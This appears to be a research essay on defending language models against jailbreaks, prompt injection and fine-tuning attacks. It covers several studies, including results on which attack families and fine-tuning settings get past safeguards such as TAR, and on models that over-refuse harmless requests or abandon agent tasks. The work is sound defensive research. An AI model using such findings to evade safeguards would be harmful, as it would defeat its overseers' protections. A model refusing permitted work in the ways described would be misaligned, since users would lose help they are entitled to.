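Attacks on images have a size limit, so developers can state exactly what a classifier should withstand. With text, an attacker can rewrite a request completely as long as the model still gives a useful answer, so researchers instead sort jailbreaks into families by tactic, such as role-play, translation or strings of meaningless characters.

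A language model can also easily score well against attacks by refusing almost everything. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 examples. The model then rejected 98.7% of attacks, but also more than 95% of ordinary harmless instructions. An attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

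### Training against a single attack

Early adversarial training for chat models used one attack. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) released HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models, along with a training method called R2D2. R2D2 keeps a pool of hostile prompts, updates them against the current model with an attack called GCG, and trains the model to refuse them. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose a string of apparently random characters to add to a request.

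The trained model resisted GCG and similar gradient attacks well, but did much worse against attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. The image classifiers trained on $L_\infty$ changes similarly failed against $L_1$ changes. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need more varied attacks.

### Pairing hostile prompts with safe answers

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) got its variety from jailbreak tactics that real users had tried. Two language models rewrote plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time. The researchers filtered out rewrites that were off topic or no longer risky, then paired each remaining jailbreak with the refusal GPT-3.5 had written for the plain request.

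Sampling tactics at random produces more varied attacks than searching for whatever works. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers, found a working attack on Vicuna-7B for 97.6% of requests. WildTeaming, which samples tactics at random, found one for 95.1%. The researchers then averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks within 30 attempts, and PAIR scored 56.1% compared with 86.8% for WildTeaming.

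The dataset also contains lookalikes, which are worded like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The model learns to answer these. The dataset has about 83,000 harmful jailbreaks, 79,000 lookalikes, and 50,000 each of plain harmful and plain harmless requests.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, started from this dataset and added prompts from three further attack methods, applying each to both harmful and harmless requests. They also changed the training responses so that the model first summarizes the answer it would give, then checks that summary against a safety policy, and only then answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. They reason that a jailbreak can hide a harmful purpose in the question, but the purpose usually shows in the answer.

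Cao and colleagues used a model without safety training to write summaries of harmful answers for training. These summaries may contain harmful content, so the developer has to hide them from users or train the model to make them safe. The researchers replaced refusals to questions about self-harm with supportive answers, because a flat refusal could do harm.

### More examples or more families?

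*WildTeaming at Scale* tested which parts of its data matter. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples without refusals, and added up to 50,000 examples of each safety type. The first three columns of results show attack success rates. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks are human-written templates from a separate collection.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildTeaming jailbreaks | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
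|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful and plain harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful jailbreaks | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Plain harmful and harmful jailbreaks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Harmful jailbreaks and lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests taught the model to refuse harmful ones but gave it little protection against jailbreaks. Training on harmful jailbreaks alone stopped 99% of new jailbreaks made in the same way, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. It had evidently learned to recognise the style of WildTeaming's jailbreaks, and this helped less against jailbreaks from another source.

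Adding lookalikes reduced the success rate of those outside jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%. The theory of misleading cues predicts this improvement when hostile and harmless prompts share surface features. The lookalikes also doubled the amount of safety data, but the amount alone does not explain the improvement well, because adding plain harmful requests also doubled it and reduced the success rate only to 36.7%.

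The researchers then varied the amount of safety data, using half as many general examples as before. With no safety data, the outside jailbreaks succeeded 74.7% of the time. With 2,000 safety examples spread over all four types, this fell to 33.7%, and with 40,000 it fell to 12.3%. Another 20,000 examples brought no improvement. By comparison, the 100,000 plain examples in the table left the success rate at 43.7%, although that model also trained on more general data.

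These experiments change the kind and amount of data but not the number of tactics. Cao and colleagues come closer to varying the number of families. They trained one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 63,000 examples whose jailbreaks all came from WildTeaming's dataset, and another on 80,000 examples that included jailbreaks from the three extra attack methods. They tested both models on TAP, which explores a tree of possible prompts, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario. Neither model had trained on these two attacks.

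| Training data | Success rate of TAP | Success rate of ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 83.1% | 91.4% |
| WildTeaming data, ordinary answers (262,000) | 59.4% | 45.1% |
| WildTeaming data, answers with a safety check (63,000) | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Four jailbreak sources, answers with a safety check (80,000) | 14.4% | 15.3% |

The extra sources cut both success rates by about 11 percentage points. The rates differed under two other automatic judges, but both attacks still became less successful. Variety probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the second model was also trained on 27% more data. ReNeLLM is the better test of resistance to unseen families, because TAP is closely related to PAIR, one of the added sources, and so is arguably a new variant of a known family.

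Changing the form of the answers had a larger effect than adding sources. It reduced TAP's success rate by almost 34 percentage points, even though the model trained on a quarter as many examples. A developer who counted only attack families would miss this effect. The full model refused about 5.5% of harmless requests, averaged over three sets, down from 7.1% before the training. A competing defence refused about a quarter, including a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room.

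Cao and colleagues also found that training on 500 random examples from the 80,000 worked about as well as training on the full dataset. Such a sample would contain about 21 harmful PAIR prompts and two from GPTFuzzer, the smallest source, so a few examples of each method may be enough. However, the model went through the small set 15 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, and only one of the four tests used a jailbreak method missing from the added sources.

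Obidov and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison between training on one family and training on several, because they kept the amount of data fixed. Their method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken a fifth of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. They trained each model on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The harmful ones were all plain requests, all jailbreaks written by people, all GCG attacks, or five of each. They tested five models against nine attacks. The table shows success rates averaged over all nine attacks, and the success rates of the most successful attack on the two weakest models.

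| Harmful training examples | Average over five models | Worst attack, DeepSeek | Worst attack, OpenChat | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.6% | 15.3% | 14.9% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 1.7% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks | 2.8% | 16.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 3.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 10.1% |

Training on the mixture was no better on average than training on plain requests, which contain no jailbreak, and it left models with the largest weakness. Jailbreaks written by people were the most effective attack on both mixture-trained models, even though five of the training examples came from that family. Training on 15 human-written jailbreaks instead protected models against those and every other attack. At this very small scale, dividing the examples between families seems to have left too few examples of the most useful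 kind.

More examples from the same three families did help. With 60 harmful examples instead of 15, the average attack success rate fell from 3.4% to about 1%, and jailbreaks written by people succeeded against DeepSeek only 1.3% of the time. However, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 10.1% to 13.0%. These requests were chosen to look harmful, so the refusal rate in everyday use should be lower.

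Training on plain harmful requests was nearly enough to make models resist attacks for Obidov and colleagues, but clearly not enough in *WildTeaming at Scale*. One likely reason is that Obidov and colleagues started with chat models that already refused most of these requests. Their method also trains only about 10,000 parameters, so it probably strengthens existing refusal behaviour. *WildTeaming at Scale* started with a base model and removed refusals from the general training data, so the model had to learn when to refuse from the new examples. The attacks also differed between the two studies, which makes the comparison uncertain.

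*TRIDENT* found that training on mixed tactics produced a safer model than training on either of two single tactics, which supports the case for variety. One of its tests asked the model to adopt a persona, a tactic absent from both single-tactic training sets. Training on a single tactic still reduced the success of such unfamiliar tactics, which the paper attributes to similarities between tactics. If that is right, developers need enough tactics to cover the main similarities, and that could be far fewer than the number of named attacks.

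### Longer attacks and larger models

An attacker can also strengthen a familiar attack, for example by adding a longer string of characters to the request. In a GCG-style attack, a longer string gives the attacker more possible combinations to search for one that works. Simulating longer strings in training takes more compute, so developers would like to train on short strings and still resist long ones.

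*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), by Fu and colleagues, gives a reason to think they can. Length here means the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. If an attacker's suffix has $M_{\text{test}}$ tokens and the training suffixes have $M_{\text{train}}$, the attack's success rises with the ratio

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

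This ratio stays constant if the training length grows with the square root of the attack length. Suppose that training on 20-token suffixes, which gives an $r$ of 0.5 against 100-token suffixes, provides acceptable protection. Keeping $r$ at 0.5 requires training on 40 tokens against 400-token suffixes and on 80 tokens against 1,600-token suffixes, so an attack 16 times longer requires training suffixes only four times longer.

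Fu and colleagues proved a bound of this form for simplified networks called linear transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In experiments with real language models, they found a clear positive correlation between the ratio and the attack success rate. The ratio shows how protection changes with length but not its starting level, so a developer still has to measure protection in at least one case.

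The result also covers only new settings within one family, such as longer suffixes, and the formula does not apply to an attacker who switches to role-play. But the result means developers may not need a separate adversary for every suffix length, which would leave more computing time for other families.

Model size affects how much a model learns from each adversary. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compares classifiers of many sizes, with and without adversarial training. Size alone did not consistently make models harder to attack, but during adversarial training larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, though each example took more computation. They also tended to keep more of their protection when the attack changed. The number of adversaries a small model needs may therefore be higher than the number a large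 one needs. However, spending more computation on an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models.

### Do jailbreaks share one mechanism?

If every jailbreak works by causing the same change inside a model, training on only one family might protect it against the others. Several teams have looked for such a change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.

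In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared each model's activations on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference over 282 requests to get a jailbreak vector, which represents that type's effect on the model. They then subtracted the vector from the model's activations while it answered successful jailbreaks of other types.

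On four models that are easy to jailbreak, every attack in the test succeeded before the intervention. Subtracting a jailbreak vector lowered the average success rate to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and vector, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from GCG's meaningless characters stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

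Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they removed from each vector the part that matched the model's own representation of harmfulness. For one Vicuna model, the average success rate after subtraction rose from 2% to 48%, so much of the vectors' effect had come from this part. For another model, MPT, it rose only from 5% to 7%. Jailbreaks that hid harmfulness more were also not reliably more successful. They conclude that hiding harmfulness is central to how jailbreaks work on most models but isn't the only factor.

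Models that accept images show a similar pattern. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, calculated the direction from the average activation of refused requests to that of successful jailbreaks for each of nine combinations of dataset and image type. All nine directions had a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

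They then used a direction from one dataset to defend against attacks of other kinds. When an image pushed the model's activations along this direction, they removed that part of the push. On the model LLaVA, the success rate fell from 85.2% to 14.9% for an attack that shuffles text and images, and from 76.1% to 11.3% for a gradient attack. The defence barely affected ordinary tasks. It was less effective when the harmful content was only in the image, with attacks still succeeding 35.3% of the time.

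Wei and colleagues disagree with Ball and colleagues about what the shared change is. They find that successful jailbreaks still produce clearly different activations from harmless requests, and that the harmful answers often include safety warnings. In their account, the model detects the harm but fails to refuse. Their evidence comes from adding images to openly harmful text, so each explanation could be right for different attacks.

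*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers indirect support for a shared mechanism. Its detector was trained on plain harmful prompts, without any jailbreaks, and tested on six jailbreak attacks against three models. It scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Replacing the training prompts with a different collection changed little. However, the detector only has to identify harmful prompts, so it could succeed even if the attacks defeat refusal in different ways.

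Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts using methods the probes had been trained on, their accuracy was at least 70% for all five models and more than 80% for three.

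Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. The probes' accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe can do worse than guessing when a feature that indicates success for the training methods indicates failure for the held-out one. They conclude that different methods exploit different features. The exception was Ministral 8B, where probes transferred consistently better.

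The two sides measured different things. A probe has to distinguish successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones, so it may pick up how each method works. Ball and colleagues only had to restore refusal, and pushing a model towards treating a request as harmful could do that however the jailbreak had worked. Successful steering is good evidence that different jailbreaks pass through a common step, but it doesn't show that they reach it in the same way.

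The steering stopped almost every jailbreak on the Qwen model, but it also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points. Ball and colleagues left out attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and accept that these may work differently.

### How the mechanism changes the count

Suppose an attacker picks at random from 35 equally common methods, each exploiting a different weakness, and training fixes only the weaknesses exploited by the methods it includes. To leave at most 5% of attacks uncovered, a developer has to train on 34 of the 35 methods. If the developer also draws methods at random, with repeats possible, bringing the expected uncovered share below 5% takes 104 draws.

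If the 35 methods instead exploit five weaknesses, with seven methods for each, five well-chosen methods are enough, but random sampling takes 14 draws. If all 35 exploit the same weakness, one method could be enough.

Even if all jailbreaks cause the same change inside a model, training on one of them may teach the model to recognise its wording without fixing the underlying weakness. This seems to have happened with the WildTeaming model that refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. If jailbreaks share a mechanism, training on one family can be enough, but only if the training data and method direct the model towards that mechanism.

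The number of families needed may also differ between models. The probes succeeded on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, so jailbreaks may have more in common when a model has little safety training to get around. If so, once a developer fixes the shared weakness, the remaining attacks could have less in common, and training on each further family could protect against fewer others. One exceptional model is weak evidence for this, and nobody has tracked how much the attacks share through successive rounds of training.

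### Prompt injection in agents

When an agent reads an email that contains a prompt injection, the safe response is to ignore the hostile instruction and finish the user's task. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious would resist every injection but be useless, so abandoned tasks are the equivalent of wrongly refused requests. OpenAI's reward for finishing the original task discourages agents from abandoning it.

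In OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded. This is weaker than the best results for jailbreaks, but the figures are not directly comparable because the attacks and tasks were different.

GPT-Red also supplied all of the held-out attacks, so the tests can't show how well the model would resist an attacker that uses different methods. To measure that, a developer would need a fixed set of injections from an independent source, such as human testers, that is never used in training.

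Harmless lookalikes might help with prompt injection, as they did with jailbreaks. Ordinary emails and web pages often contain instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday, and a user may want the agent to follow some of them. If every instruction in the training documents is hostile, an agent can lower its loss by ignoring all instructions in documents. Adding documents with legitimate instructions would remove that shortcut, though the benefit is inferred from the jailbreak experiments.

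## How tamper-resistance training simulates fine-tuning attacks

Simulating a fine-tuning attack takes more work than simulating a jailbreak. The developer has to train a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure what the attacker gained, and change the original so that an attacker would gain less from the same training.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains language models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It is a useful case because they listed their training and test adversaries and measured what happened when they left one kind out.

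### Self-destructing models

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The goal was to release a model that works normally on desirable tasks but, ideally, is no easier to fine-tune for a harmful task than a network with random weights. The developer has to specify the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

Their algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps and then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to solve

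$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{desired}}(\theta)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ are the copy's weights after $k$ steps. The minus sign rewards the defender when the attacker's loss is high. The simulated attacker improves too, because training also adjusts its learning rate and its final prediction layer to make the attack as effective as possible.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that read professional biographies. The desirable task was identifying the person's profession, and the harmful one was identifying their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network learned the harmful task from ten examples. The test attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and keep the best. Even so, fine-tuning the protected model on the harmful task worked about as well as fine-tuning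 a random network, whatever the amount of data.

A simpler defence, which removed gender information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect on the attacker. With the full method, 16 simulated steps were enough, even though the test attacker could train for up to 1,000. The experiment used one tiny model and one yes-or-no task, so it didn't show whether the approach would work on a large language model.

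### One training step of TAR

TAR first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. To suppress hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assign each token a fixed random vector and train the model so that its activations on hazardous text point along these vectors. They also train it as usual on harmless text to preserve its other abilities. When they skipped the initial safeguard, the finished model's accuracy on hazardous questions, measured before any attack, was 19.2 percentage points higher.

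The tamper-resistance stage then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Draw an attack at random from the list of training adversaries.
2. Run it for 64 steps on the current weights.
3. Measure the safety loss on the attacked model, using hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss and apply it to the weights as they were before the attack.
5. Add a gradient that preserves general ability, update the original weights and discard the attacked ones.

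For the third step, the researchers set aside a fifth of the hazardous text. Otherwise, the defence could learn to block memorization of particular passages while leaving the subject itself easy to relearn.

The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

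Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the list of training adversaries, $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the safety loss, which is low when the attack fails. The expectation means that the objective is an average over attacks.

The second term protects general ability:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

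$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, computed on harmless text $x$. The other part keeps the activations $h_\theta$ close to those of the model before tamper-resistance training, $h_{\theta_0}$. The constants $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the balance between the tamper-resistance and retain terms. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered general accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

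### The first-order shortcut

The fourth step hides a difficulty. The safety loss depends on the attacked weights, but the developer can only change the original ones, so the exact gradient has to account for how the original weights affect every step of the attack. If the attack takes $K$ plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_0}L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)=\Big[(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\Big]\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

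In this formula only, $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the start of the attack and $\theta_K$ for the weights at the end. $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. For a model with eight billion weights, each of these matrices would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Programs can compute the product without writing the matrices out, but this still takes a great deal of computation for a long attack on a large model.

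TAR replaces everything in the large brackets with the identity matrix $I$. This treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, so a gradient computed at the end of the attack applies unchanged at the start. The method is first-order because it drops the second derivatives.

The approximation can be very poor. Suppose a model has a single weight, which the attacker tries to set to 3 by minimizing $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after 64 steps only about 0.1% of the original distance remains. The defender's choice of starting point therefore hardly affects where the attack ends, but the approximation assumes that moving the start by 1 also moves the end by 1. Large networks are more complicated and may have starting points from which the attack does badly. TAR's results suggest that training with the approximation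 can find some of them, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

### Why entropy worked better than negated loss

Fine-tuning on hazardous text lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Henderson and colleagues negated the attacker's loss, so the defender's loss was low when $p$ was tiny after the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this approach. The loss has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make training diverge. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered quickly. Capping the loss prevented the divergence, but the attack still recovered.

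They maximized entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

$$L_{\text{TR}}=\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and training averages it over positions in the text. The sum is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. The Llama 3 model in these experiments has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 11.76.

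Maximizing loss and maximizing entropy can lead to different results on a question with two possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9, which seems to favour the defender, but an attacker can recover the correct answer by reversing the model's choice. Henderson and colleagues recognised this danger and added a correction to the simulated attacker to prevent it. The entropy of the 0.1% prediction is only 0.008, compared with 0.69 when the model gives each answer 50%, so maximizing entropy pushes the model towards 50%, where its output gives no information about which answer is correct.

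With the entropy loss, the defence eventually worked throughout the 64-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the earlier method, which used a capped loss, to language models. After attack, the model trained with the earlier method answered 50.6% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for TAR. Its general accuracy was also lower than TAR's. The two methods differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

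For refusals, TAR uses a different safety loss, which checks whether the attacked model still prefers refusing a harmful request to complying with it.

### Six training adversaries and 26 test attacks

The six biosecurity adversaries each pair one of two learning rates with one of three data schedules. Two of the schedules use hazardous biology text, each from a different collection. The third starts with harmless data and switches to hazardous data at a random point, on average two thirds of the way through.

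Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They used multiple-choice questions on related expert knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on these questions, and they do not measure whether someone could build a weapon. The table also includes two models with safeguards for other subjects, each tested against 24 attacks.

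| Subject | Training adversaries | Hazardous questions, no defence | Hazardous questions, TAR after attack | General accuracy, no defence | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 6 | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 9 | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This was a large improvement on earlier safeguards. The best of the four other safeguards in the main biosecurity comparison averaged 61.3% after the same attacks, and TAR's initial safeguard averaged 61.6% without the tamper-resistance stage. But the biosecurity model lost 12.6 points of general accuracy, about 30% of its margin over random guessing.

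Attackers did not consistently recover less when training used more adversaries. They recovered about 9% of the undefended model's lead over guessing with nine training adversaries, 22% with six and 17% with four. The subjects, data and test attacks all differed, so this comparison does not establish whether more adversaries help.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, including one test of 5,000. The published version claims only hundreds.

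### Which attacks got through

Accuracy averaged 35.2%, but the results fall into two very different groups. In 18 of the 26 biosecurity attacks, accuracy ended at 30% or lower, with an average close to chance. In the other eight, it ended between 43% and 68%. The following breakdown matches these scores to the attacks in the order the paper lists them.

| What distinguished the test attack | Number of attacks | Accuracy after attack |
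|---|---|---|
| Longer run on familiar hazardous data | 2 | 25% |
| Hazardous data from an unseen collection | 2 | 24% |
| Harmless data only | 2 | 24% |
| Both harmless and hazardous data | 2 | 28–30% |
| Different batch size | 4 | 24–28% |
| Gradual increase in learning rate at the start | 2 | 25% |
| Different optimization algorithm | 6 | 24–44% |
| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 2 | 52–53% |
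| Lower learning rate than in training | 2 | 60–61% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 2 | 62–68% |

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. None of the six training adversaries used this technique, and attacks that used it almost completely removed the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness to these attacks varies, as it does for some learning rates outside the training range. They take this as evidence that TAR is sensitive to the choice of training adversaries.

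The 12 attacks in the table that changed only the data, length or batch size all failed. The other 14 changed how training moves the weights, and eight of those at least partly succeeded. The six training adversaries, which all used much the same training method, seem to have covered the range of possible data much better than the range of possible methods. Adding three more biology collections would probably not have fixed that.

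But leaving a setting out of training did not always create a weakness. The four cybersecurity adversaries used the same two learning rates as the biosecurity ones, yet the cybersecurity model stayed near chance at the lower, untrained rate that broke the biosecurity model.

On biosecurity, an attacker who can try several methods should expect a score of about 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Training against six adversaries therefore gave very little protection in the worst case, even though it halved the average score.

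TAR stopped 18 of 26 fine-tuning attacks, but that rate also can't be generalized to all fine-tuning attacks, because the 26 are not a random sample. The researchers chose many of them early on and added others after finding that they broke intermediate versions of the method. These additions made the test harder, but the researchers then improved the method against at least one of them, so that attack was no longer really unseen. Many of the 26 also come in pairs that differ only in learning rate, and the batch-size attacks are four versions of one idea.

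### What one more data schedule added

An earlier version of TAR did not simulate attacks that train on harmless data first, and it failed against them. The researchers therefore added this kind of attack to training and compared the biosecurity model with and without it. This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of adding adversaries.

| Training adversaries | Average accuracy after all attacks | Accuracy after the harmless-data-first attack |
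|---|---|---|
| Without the schedule | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the schedule | 35.2% | 29.7% |

The schedule nearly eliminated the weakness it was meant to fix, even though the simulated attack lasted only 64 steps and the test attack was much longer. It also seems to have helped against other attacks. The average over 26 attacks fell by 9.7 points, or about 252 points in total. Two of the 26 use this kind of schedule. If both improved by 29 points, they account for 58 of the 252, and the other 24 improved by an average of about 8 points.

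One possible reason is that the harmless data moves the weights before the hazardous training begins. The defence then has to work from many starting points near the released model, which could make it more robust to other attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

If the comparison removed the schedule at both learning rates, then adding it raised the number of adversaries from four to six and the number of data schedules from two to three. Adding a third collection of hazardous text instead would have changed both numbers in the same way, but there was no such comparison. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having two more adversaries and how much came from having a new kind. The researchers also picked this schedule because it exposed a serious weakness, so a schedule picked at random would probably have helped less.

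Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. That is plausible for learning rates, which a developer can add to the simulated attacks. It is less certain for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because training against it might interfere with training against the other attacks, as happened with warping and $L_\infty$ changes in image classifiers. It might also reduce the model's general ability.

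### Longer simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps during training, then tested the results with a 1,000-step attack using hazardous text from an unseen collection. In the test, the attacker's loss stayed high for a while, then fell as the attack began to work. Longer simulated attacks tended to make this plateau higher and longer.

The protection therefore lasted well beyond the number of steps simulated in training, but it eventually failed. Henderson and colleagues had also found that simulating more steps helped. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that a developer should simulate as many steps as possible, but they chose 64 to limit the computation required.

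A longer simulation makes the attack stronger and also supplies attacks of more lengths. To save time, TAR measures the safety loss at several points along each run, for example after every fourth step. A 64-step run then supplies attacks of 16 different lengths, while an 8-step run supplies two. These attacks are not independent, since each contains all the shorter ones, but part of the benefit of longer runs may come from this extra variety.

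The length of the simulated attack also matters when comparing published results for TAR. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that one later re-implementation simulates one step, while the original simulates 64, so a poor result for that version is weak evidence about the original method.

### Weaker results for refusals

TAR worked much less well when the safeguard was refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated three adversaries and made only 100 updates. They then used five combinations of settings to fine-tune the model on a different dataset of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The table shows the average success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks before and after this tampering. The last column is a score for ordinary conversation.

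| Safeguard | Jailbreak success before tampering | Jailbreak success after tampering | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| R2D2 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

TAR had the lowest attack success rate after tampering, but it was only 8.6 points below that of ordinary refusal training. Before tampering, TAR's rate was 16.7 points higher than refusal training's, and TAR also made the model worse at conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise resistance to jailbreaks before tampering, and suggest combining TAR with a method that does.

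A model's resistance to hostile prompts is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to fine-tuning. Representation rerouting, which pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original direction, was the best safeguard before tampering but the worst after it. R2D2, which trained against one kind of jailbreak, did not resist tampering either. However, R2D2 and RepNoise used different underlying models, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

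The refusal attacks were also fairly short. They took about 170 steps (ten passes through 541 conversations in batches of 32), compared with 500 for most of the biosecurity attacks. One likely reason for the weaker protection is that the model can still produce harmful answers, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. Training on a single dataset may have contributed, since all three adversaries share one data schedule. The refusal and biosecurity experiments differed in subject, safety loss, number of updates and adversaries, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

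### The cost of more adversaries and longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They do most of the extra computation in the simulated attacks. A rough estimate counts passes, where one pass means running a batch through the model and computing a gradient. If each update runs $m$ attacks of $K$ steps, measures the safety loss after every $s$ steps and uses one more pass to preserve general ability, then $N$ updates need about

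$$N\left(m\Big(K+\frac{K}{s}\Big)+1\right)$$

passes. The table applies this to 750 updates with a measurement after every fourth step. It assumes that all batches cost the same and ignores the time spent moving data between processors.

| Simulated attacks in each update | Passes per update | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attack of 8 steps | 11 | 8,250 |
| One attack of 64 steps | 81 | 60,750 |
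| One attack of 500 steps | 626 | 469,500 |
| Six attacks of 64 steps | 481 | 360,750 |

The second row is closest to the biosecurity experiment. In that row, the defender runs about 60,750 passes, which is over 120 times as much computation as an attacker uses to fine-tune once for 500 steps. The defender does this only once, while each attacker has to fine-tune the model separately unless someone shares the altered weights.

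The computation needed for training grows almost in proportion to the length of the simulated attack. Simulating 500-step attacks, the length used in testing, would take nearly eight times as much computation as simulating 64-step attacks. This is one reason to look for defences that don't rely on simulated fine-tuning, such as filtering pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

Adding adversaries to the list doesn't increase the compute per update, because each update draws only one. But the model then trains against each adversary less often, as with random sampling of image attacks. If TAR draws them equally often, 750 updates include about 125 runs of each adversary when there are six, but only 12 or 13 when there are 60. Keeping 125 runs for each of the 60 would take 7,500 updates and about 607,500 passes. A worst-case objective would have to run all 60 attacks for every update,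 which would take about 4,800 passes each time.

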